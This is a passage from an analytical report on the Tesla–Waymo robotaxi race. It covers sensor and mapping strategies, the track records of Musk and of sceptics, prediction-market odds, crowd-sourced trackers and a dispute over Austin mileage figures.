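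Xiaomi, by contrast, expanded its use of lidar after a fatal crash. In March 2025 an SU7 without lidar hit a concrete barrier at roadworks at night while its driver-assistance system was in use, killing three people. Xiaomi said the system had detected the obstacle and warned the driver, who took over seconds before the impact. The company then fitted lidar to every version of its next model, the YU7. Lidar might have detected the barrier earlier, but one crash cannot show that, and Xiaomi also needed to repair its reputation.

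Mobileye builds detailed maps without a survey. Its customers' cars, from several carmakers, detect lane lines, signs and road edges as they drive and send short descriptions to Mobileye, which combines them into a map. Mobileye puts the data at about 10 kilobytes per kilometre. The United States has about 6.7 million kilometres of public road, so data for all of it would come to roughly 67 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Such a map can spread as fast as the cars that supply its data, which removes much of the objection that maps are slow and expensive to make, though it is still weakest on quiet roads.

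Wayve uses neither a survey nor a crowd-built map. In 2025 it drove its test cars in 90 cities in 90 days, with a person at the wheel, to show that one end-to-end network could cope with unfamiliar places. The drive is weak evidence of safety, because Wayve chose the routes and its drivers could take over at any time. Nissan plans to sell cars with Wayve's software from its 2027 financial year. The prototype carried 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar, so the network's ability to drive in new cities does not depend on using cameras alone. Waabi, another developer that Axios groups with Tesla and Wayve, also relies on end-to-end networks.

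Some Western carmakers are adding lidar as they prepare to let drivers look away from the road. Rivian announced in December 2025 that its R2 would have lidar from late 2026, and General Motors plans to include it in a 2028 Cadillac that will drive itself on some motorways without the driver watching. Volvo dropped lidar from the EX90 after problems with its supplier, Luminar, so its decision is better evidence about that supplier than about lidar itself.

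Lidar is spreading in private cars that don't use HD maps, and several large carmakers consider it worth the cost even when a human driver is responsible. No company has yet run a large driverless fleet with lidar but without an HD map. Such a fleet would show how much of Waymo's safety record depends on the map, which sales of supervised cars cannot show.

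## How outside observers judge the claims

Fleet sizes and mileages record what Tesla and Waymo have already done, but much of the argument is about what they will do next. Engineers, reporters, investors and gamblers use very different methods to predict this. One way to weigh their opinions is to check how their earlier forecasts turned out.

### Musk's forecasts

Elon Musk has made dated forecasts about self-driving since 2013. At least 32 of them were due by the end of 2025. Of these, 28 failed, three came partly true and one came fully true. Many repeat an earlier forecast with a later date, so 28 overstates the number of separate mistakes. But each time he was wrong, he had expected the technology too soon.

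| Made | Musk's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | It did not |
| April 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First public rides in June 2025; about 1,300 vehicles by December 2026 |
| January 2025 | A paid, unsupervised service in Austin in June 2025 | Opened on 22 June with an employee in each car |
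| April 2025 | Owners could sleep while their cars drove, in many cities, by the end of 2025 | Owners must still watch the road |
| June 2025 | A car would drive itself from the factory to a customer's home by 28 June | It did |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for probably half the US population by the end of 2025 | Two metropolitan areas, with employees aboard |
| September 2025 | No safety drivers by the end of 2025 | First rides without one in January 2026 |
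| January 2026 | Cybercab production to start in April 2026 | Started, but slowly |

CleanTechnica's *Tesla vs. Waymo Continued, & Elon Musk’s Big 2025 Robotaxi Rollout Miss* (2025) notes that by October 2025 Musk had cut his robotaxi forecast from covering half the population to covering about eight areas. Tesla reached seven cities in October 2026, more than nine months after the deadline.

Musk's recent forecasts have been more accurate about things Tesla could schedule within a few months, such as a launch date or the start of production, and least accurate about when the software would be safe without supervision. Popa (2026), in *Tesla FSD "acid test" vs Austin robotaxi crash reality*, judges Tesla by Musk's own test of whether the owner can sleep through the drive, which no customer's car passes yet.

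Two more of Musk's forecasts can be checked at the end of December 2026. He predicted millions of fully autonomous Teslas in the second half of the year, and fully autonomous cars in a quarter to a half of the United States. Tesla has about 1,300 robotaxis, some of them supervised, and the first target is more than a thousand times that number.

The dates matter to investors because Musk says a software update will then be enough to make millions of customers' cars driverless. According to Hetzner (2025), in *Tesla’s robotaxi service launched last week*, Musk had told them for almost nine years that every Tesla built since October 2016 had the hardware to drive itself. In 2023 he predicted that 3 million cars would suddenly become able to drive themselves. He has since admitted that cars with Hardware 3 cannot, which removes about four million cars from the plan.

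Some investors sued, alleging that Musk's timelines had misled them. In September 2024 a US judge dismissed the case, accepting Tesla's argument that the statements were "corporate puffery", or vague optimism.

Other industry executives shared Musk's optimism. The roboticist Rodney Brooks tracks 20 forecasts about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) reports that 18 had come due and none of those came true.

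### The sceptics' record

Brooks, who built robots at MIT and founded a company that sold them to factories, published dated forecasts on 1 January 2018 and scores them every year. Most say that something will happen no earlier than a given date. He correctly predicted that driverless taxis would not serve ten major American cities before 2025. Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas in February 2026.

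He was too pessimistic about the service itself. In 2018 he expected that before 2032 no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pickup and drop-off points, even within part of a major city. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's in San Francisco looked and felt like one, eight years early. He withheld full credit because remote staff sometimes help the cars.

A commenter on calvinfo's forum post of the *2026 Predictions Scorecard* calls this "rules lawyering". The commenter points out that Waymo reported about 10,000 miles per disengagement in California in 2024, and argues that a car which needs help so rarely is self-driving. But a disengagement is a person taking over from the software during testing, while Brooks is concerned with cars asking remote workers for advice, which he says people believe happens every few miles. Both rates could be true of the same car.

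Brooks argues that the rate of human intervention will decide whether robotaxis make money. A power cut that put out many traffic lights in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed why remote help matters. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked junctions until the company paused the service.

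Brooks's forecasts about Tesla have held up poorly. In January 2026 he wrote that the company was "not on a path to becoming a real service" and that the Cybercab was years from realistic deployment. Tesla began rides without an employee in the car three weeks later, and the Cybercab carried its first passengers in September. He also predicts that only Waymo and Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States in the years to 2035. That could still prove right, but it looks much less likely than it did.

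Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday and calls himself a Tesla sceptic, bet that Tesla's Austin launch would not happen by the end of August 2025. In *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, from January 2026, he accepts that his credibility took a hit when it did. He had also predicted that no car would reach Level 4 without lidar or something like it. He later allowed that another year of AI progress might be enough, and said he would be "officially super wrong" if Tesla managed it with cameras alone by summer 2026.

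By July, Tesla had reported 380,000 unsupervised miles. Reeves's remaining defence is that Tesla's claim to Level 4 is debatable, because remote workers sometimes drive its robotaxis out of trouble.

Notes on a Manifold market, apparently also by Reeves, show why he changed his mind. In November 2025 he suspected that Tesla was keeping its autonomous mileage so low that it could have a clean record by luck. This was a sensible suspicion then, but it became harder to maintain as the fleet's driverless mileage passed a million.

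### Betting on Tesla

On the prediction market Polymarket, people bet real money on whether events will happen. A share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so a price of 21 cents implies a 21 per cent chance. Metaculus, a forecasting site, combines its users' estimates without betting. On the Metaculus question *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability* (tdevassal, 2021), 122 forecasters gave a 1 per cent chance in a year when Musk said he was highly confident. The table sets that forecast beside three Polymarket prices, two from Electrek and one from Polymarket itself.

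| Forecasters | Event | Implied chance | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2021 | Tesla demonstrates full autonomy by the end of 2021 | 1% | No |
| Polymarket, mid-2025 | Tesla opens a driverless service to the public before August 2025 | 21% | No |
| Polymarket, mid-2025 | Tesla launches unsupervised FSD by the end of 2025 | 59% | No |
| Polymarket, May 2026 | Tesla launches robotaxis in California by the end of June 2026 | 13% | No |

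A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated chance and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no) and take the average, so lower is better. These four average 0.10. Always saying 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, but always saying "no" would have scored a perfect zero, so it is unclear from these forecasts whether the forecasters were skilled or just pessimistic.

Traders made their biggest mistake when they put the odds at 59 per cent, and they corrected it in steps. The odds were high until late June 2025, when Tesla opened its robotaxi service with an employee in the passenger seat. According to Sherwood News, the odds fell to their lowest level yet after Musk's comments on a later earnings call.

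Betting questions about Tesla are also hard to word. Hetzner reports that people had bet $7.2 million on whether Tesla would launch its robotaxi service in June 2025. Tesla did launch, but only for invited riders, and the rules required a service open to the public. On the last day the odds of a "yes" were 2 per cent. One account had bought 420,000 shares at about 12 cents each, which cost roughly $50,000 and would have paid $420,000. Musk had described the bet as a "money-making opportunity", and Electrek found someone who lost $50,000 by following his advice.

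Small differences in the rules can greatly change a prediction market's price. One Polymarket contract covered whether Tesla would launch a "driverless" service by 30 June 2026, but its rules allowed an employee aboard who was not positioned to take the controls. Trades listed by Struct show it at 99.9 cents about nine months before the deadline, when every Tesla robotaxi still carried an employee. Another contract had the same deadline but excluded any service in which a person had to be ready to intervene. Polymarket's *Tesla launches unsupervised full self driving (FSD) by...?* showed a 44 per cent chance of that around the start of 2026. Quoting either price as the odds of a "driverless Tesla" would mislead people who had not read the rules.

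Prediction markets also need a way to settle disputed outcomes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Kalshi leaves disputed cases to a member of staff, while its rival Polymarket has a much more complicated procedure. On Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?*, the market's creator wrote that nobody had anticipated the employee in the passenger seat, and had to add a rule for it. The market stood at 11 per cent at the time. Manifold uses play money, so mistakes there have no financial cost.

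Forecasters have done well on narrower questions. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate a commercial ride-hailing* (2025) asked for the number at the end of 2025 and counted services with safety drivers. The 32 participants' final forecast put 57 per cent on "2 or 3", the correct answer, but they made it after most of the year had passed. Brooks wrote that Tesla was not operating in San Francisco at the end of 2025, because he did not count a car with a person in the driver's seat.

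### Academics, engineers, reporters and banks

Safety academics tend to ask for more miles and more disclosure. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on automated-vehicle safety for about 30 years, told an interviewer that people drive about 100 million miles for each death. The interviewer repeated this in a comment at Understanding AI to argue that the absence of deaths in a small fleet proves little. Missy Cummings, who defended Tesla's old radar, had been a director of Veoneer, which made radar and other car-safety sensors. Tesla's supporters raised this when NHTSA appointed her as an adviser, though her argument does not depend on it.

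David Zipper is sceptical of both Tesla and Waymo. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), he answers his own question with "we don't know" and criticises journalists as well as companies for promising that robotaxis will transform road safety. His caution is justified for deaths but too strong for injuries, where Waymo, by its own count, and the insurers' institute both report a large reduction.

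Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work until 2022, argued on the No Priors podcast in 2024 that Tesla has a software problem while Waymo has a hardware problem, and that software problems are easier to solve. He knows Tesla's software far better than most commentators. But his argument assumes that Tesla's cameras already capture enough information, which Waymo disputes, and Tesla had a hardware problem too, with Hardware 3.

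Reporters sometimes gather evidence that nobody else has. For Understanding AI's *What I learned watching 78 videos from Tesla's Austin robotaxis*, a reporter watched 16 hours of riders' footage from the first weeks of the service, including uneventful trips, and found eight fairly minor mistakes. In one, the car tried to let a passenger out in a left-turn lane. At an average of 15 mph, the footage covers about 240 miles, or one mistake every 30 miles. Tesla had invited the riders, many of them fans, but they published the cars' mistakes too.

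Martinez, a critic quoted in Fortune (2025), thought such errors proved that Tesla should not have launched even ten cars. He also warned that every added car raises the chance of a collision. More cars do mean more collisions in total, but the rate per mile stays the same unless the software or the streets change.

Some journalists have changed their views. In CleanTechnica's *The Tesla vs. Waymo Battle Rages on with New Comments* (December 2025), a writer who had argued several years earlier that Waymo could not compete with Tesla said he now leaned towards the case for Waymo. The article appeared about six weeks before Tesla removed employees from its first cars.

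Financial analysts base much of their valuation of Tesla on its future robotaxi business. Robotaxis made up 59 per cent of the Canadian bank RBC's price target for Tesla's shares in mid-2025, according to DSHR's Blog (2025). Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, wrote in June 2025 that Tesla could be worth $2 trillion by the end of 2026 in his optimistic case, as Fortune (2025) reported. By December he thought the shares could reach $800 in 2026, according to Gizmodo's *Comparisons Between Waymo and Tesla Miss How Strange the Robotaxi Race Is*. The shares had just closed at a record $489.88, which was still their closing high in June 2026, according to iTiger's *Tesla's Stock Rips Higher After a Long-awaited Update to Self-driving Technology*.

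Hetzner explains that a share price is weak evidence about self-driving because investors can pay for distant profits even if Tesla misses every deadline, whereas a bet with a deadline is either won or lost. On the first trading day after the Austin launch, the shares rose while the betting odds collapsed.

In June 2026 the bank JPMorgan judged that Tesla was keeping its robotaxi fleet small on purpose. Musk told investors much the same in July, saying that safety was the constraint, according to DSHR's Blog's *More On Robotaxis* (2026). Tesla had 42 robotaxis on the Texas register in late May and 420 autonomous vehicles in early September, which supports JPMorgan's view. That view rules out a shortage of cars, which few people suspected, but leaves open how good the software was, since Tesla could have limited the fleet because its software was not yet safe enough.

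Insider Monkey's *Alphabet’s Waymo Leads on Safety*, from August 2026, says that Waymo leads on safety but Tesla could still close the gap. It cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the worldwide robotaxi market will be worth $415 billion in 2035. A market that size could support both companies, but Insider Monkey has a reason to favor large forecasts because it promotes shares to its readers.

### Crowd-sourced trackers

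Volunteer Tesla owners try to fill the gaps in the official data by logging their trips on the FSD Community Tracker and recording when they had to take over. For one 2024 version of the software, the distance they recorded between critical takeovers was about 13 times AMCI Testing's figure.

The choice of roads alone can have a large effect on the reported distance between interventions. Suppose a version of FSD needs a critical intervention every 200 miles in cities and every 2,000 miles on motorways. Owners who split their driving equally between the two would report one every 364 miles. If the people who log their trips do 80 per cent of their driving on motorways, the tracker would show one every 714 miles, almost twice the distance, for the same software.

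Other biases are harder to estimate. Owners frightened by their car may stop using FSD and stop logging. Regular users learn where the car fails on their commute and take over before it does. But people may also be more likely to log a bad trip than a dull one. Trackers are therefore more useful for comparing versions than for giving an absolute rate, and the comparison is useful only if the same people keep reporting.

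Robotaxi Tracker bases its vehicle counts partly on sightings, so the counts probably miss cars in places with few enthusiasts and may still include cars that have left service. Since 28 May 2026, Texas has required companies to register their automated vehicles, which provides an official check. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) reported the first count, which was 577 vehicles for Waymo and 42 for Tesla. Registration does not show how many of the cars are on the road on a given day, so sightings are still useful.

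### Who is winning in Austin?

Robotaxi Tracker also charts the mileage the companies report. In October 2026 an X user, Jason Scharf, posted its chart for Austin and suggested that the competition there might already be over. Musk replied, "It was never a real contest." Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, traced the figures, which were 438,000 driverless miles in a week for Tesla and 406,000 for Waymo. Both figures are genuine, but there are questions about how much they prove.

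- Do the figures cover the same period? Tesla's is for the week ending 18 October. Waymo's is its weekly average from April to June, because Waymo publishes about three months after each quarter ends. Over that spring quarter Waymo drove about 5.3 million miles in Austin, while Tesla's unsupervised total for all cities had reached only 380,000 by July. Waymo would have needed to grow by just 8 per cent in Austin since the spring to be ahead in October.
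- Is either figure a best case? Tesla's was 30 per cent higher than the week before, when it drove about 337,000 miles and would have been behind even Waymo's spring average.
- Why this city? Austin is where Tesla's service began. If Tesla's record week of 558,000 miles nationally was the same week, Austin supplied 78 per cent of it. Only about a tenth of Waymo's miles are there. Nationally, Waymo drove about seven times as many as Tesla.
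- What do the figures count? They count miles with no employee in the car. They do not show how many passengers rode, how long they waited or how often the cars crashed.
- Who supplied the data? Each company reported its own miles, and Robotaxi Tracker put them on one chart. Its caption explains the difference in dates, but a caption is easy to lose when people share an image.

The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that Tesla's best week in Austin beat Waymo's spring average there. That is still impressive growth for a fleet that had barely started in the spring. A fair comparison won't be possible until about the end of March 2027, when Waymo should publish its October to December figures.

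Lambert also compared Tesla's best week with Waymo's spring average, so the sevenfold gap probably understated Waymo's lead in October. The lead may have shrunk since then. Tesla has announced 10 million autonomous miles, which implies much higher weekly mileage, though that total may include supervised driving.

Musk had made a similar boast in December 2025. Electrek responded by comparing him to a racing driver who sees a rival in his mirror and thinks he is ahead, when the rival is about to lap him. The comparison fit the mileage at the time, but a gap in mileage does not show which company is progressing faster.

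### Why informed people still disagree

Many disagreements about Tesla are about what "driverless" means. For some people it means an empty driver's seat, which Tesla achieved in 2025. Others would wait until there is no employee in the car, until remote driving ends, or until an owner can sleep on the way to work. All four standards are reasonable, and Tesla has met only the first two.

People also judge the claims by different precedents. Musk's record suggests discounting anything he promises, while the record of neural networks since 2012 suggests that problems that seem stuck can be solved quickly. Reeves takes both seriously. In AGI Friday he writes that Musk made the same promise for each generation of Tesla's hardware and was wrong each time, but also that his own Tesla has driven him thousands of miles without a safety-critical intervention. He rightly refuses to rely on that experience.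 By the formula used earlier for Tesla's unsupervised miles, driving 3,000 miles without an intervention shows only that such interventions happen less than once every 1,000 miles, and human drivers go hundreds of thousands of miles between injury crashes.

Careful analysts can also reach different conclusions about Tesla from the same NHTSA crash data, because comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires so many assumptions. In AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, Reeves needed a "dizzying number of assumptions" for every company except Waymo, which publishes far more data.

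Tesla's approach and its rivals' might suit different markets, one taxis and the other private cars, and the Chinese carmakers that use lidar without HD maps belong to neither side. Some of the dispute comes from assuming that only one technology can win. Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, for example, presents the future of self-driving as depending on which of the two does.

Optimists and pessimists may agree about today's figures and differ only about growth. Suppose Waymo starts with seven times Tesla's mileage and doubles its own every six months, roughly its pace between November 2025 and the spring of 2026. Tesla would catch up in about eight months if it doubled its mileage every two months, but would need seven years if it doubled every five. Tesla's pace depends mainly on how soon it trusts its software in more cars and cities, and outsiders can observe that decision only after the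 company has made it.
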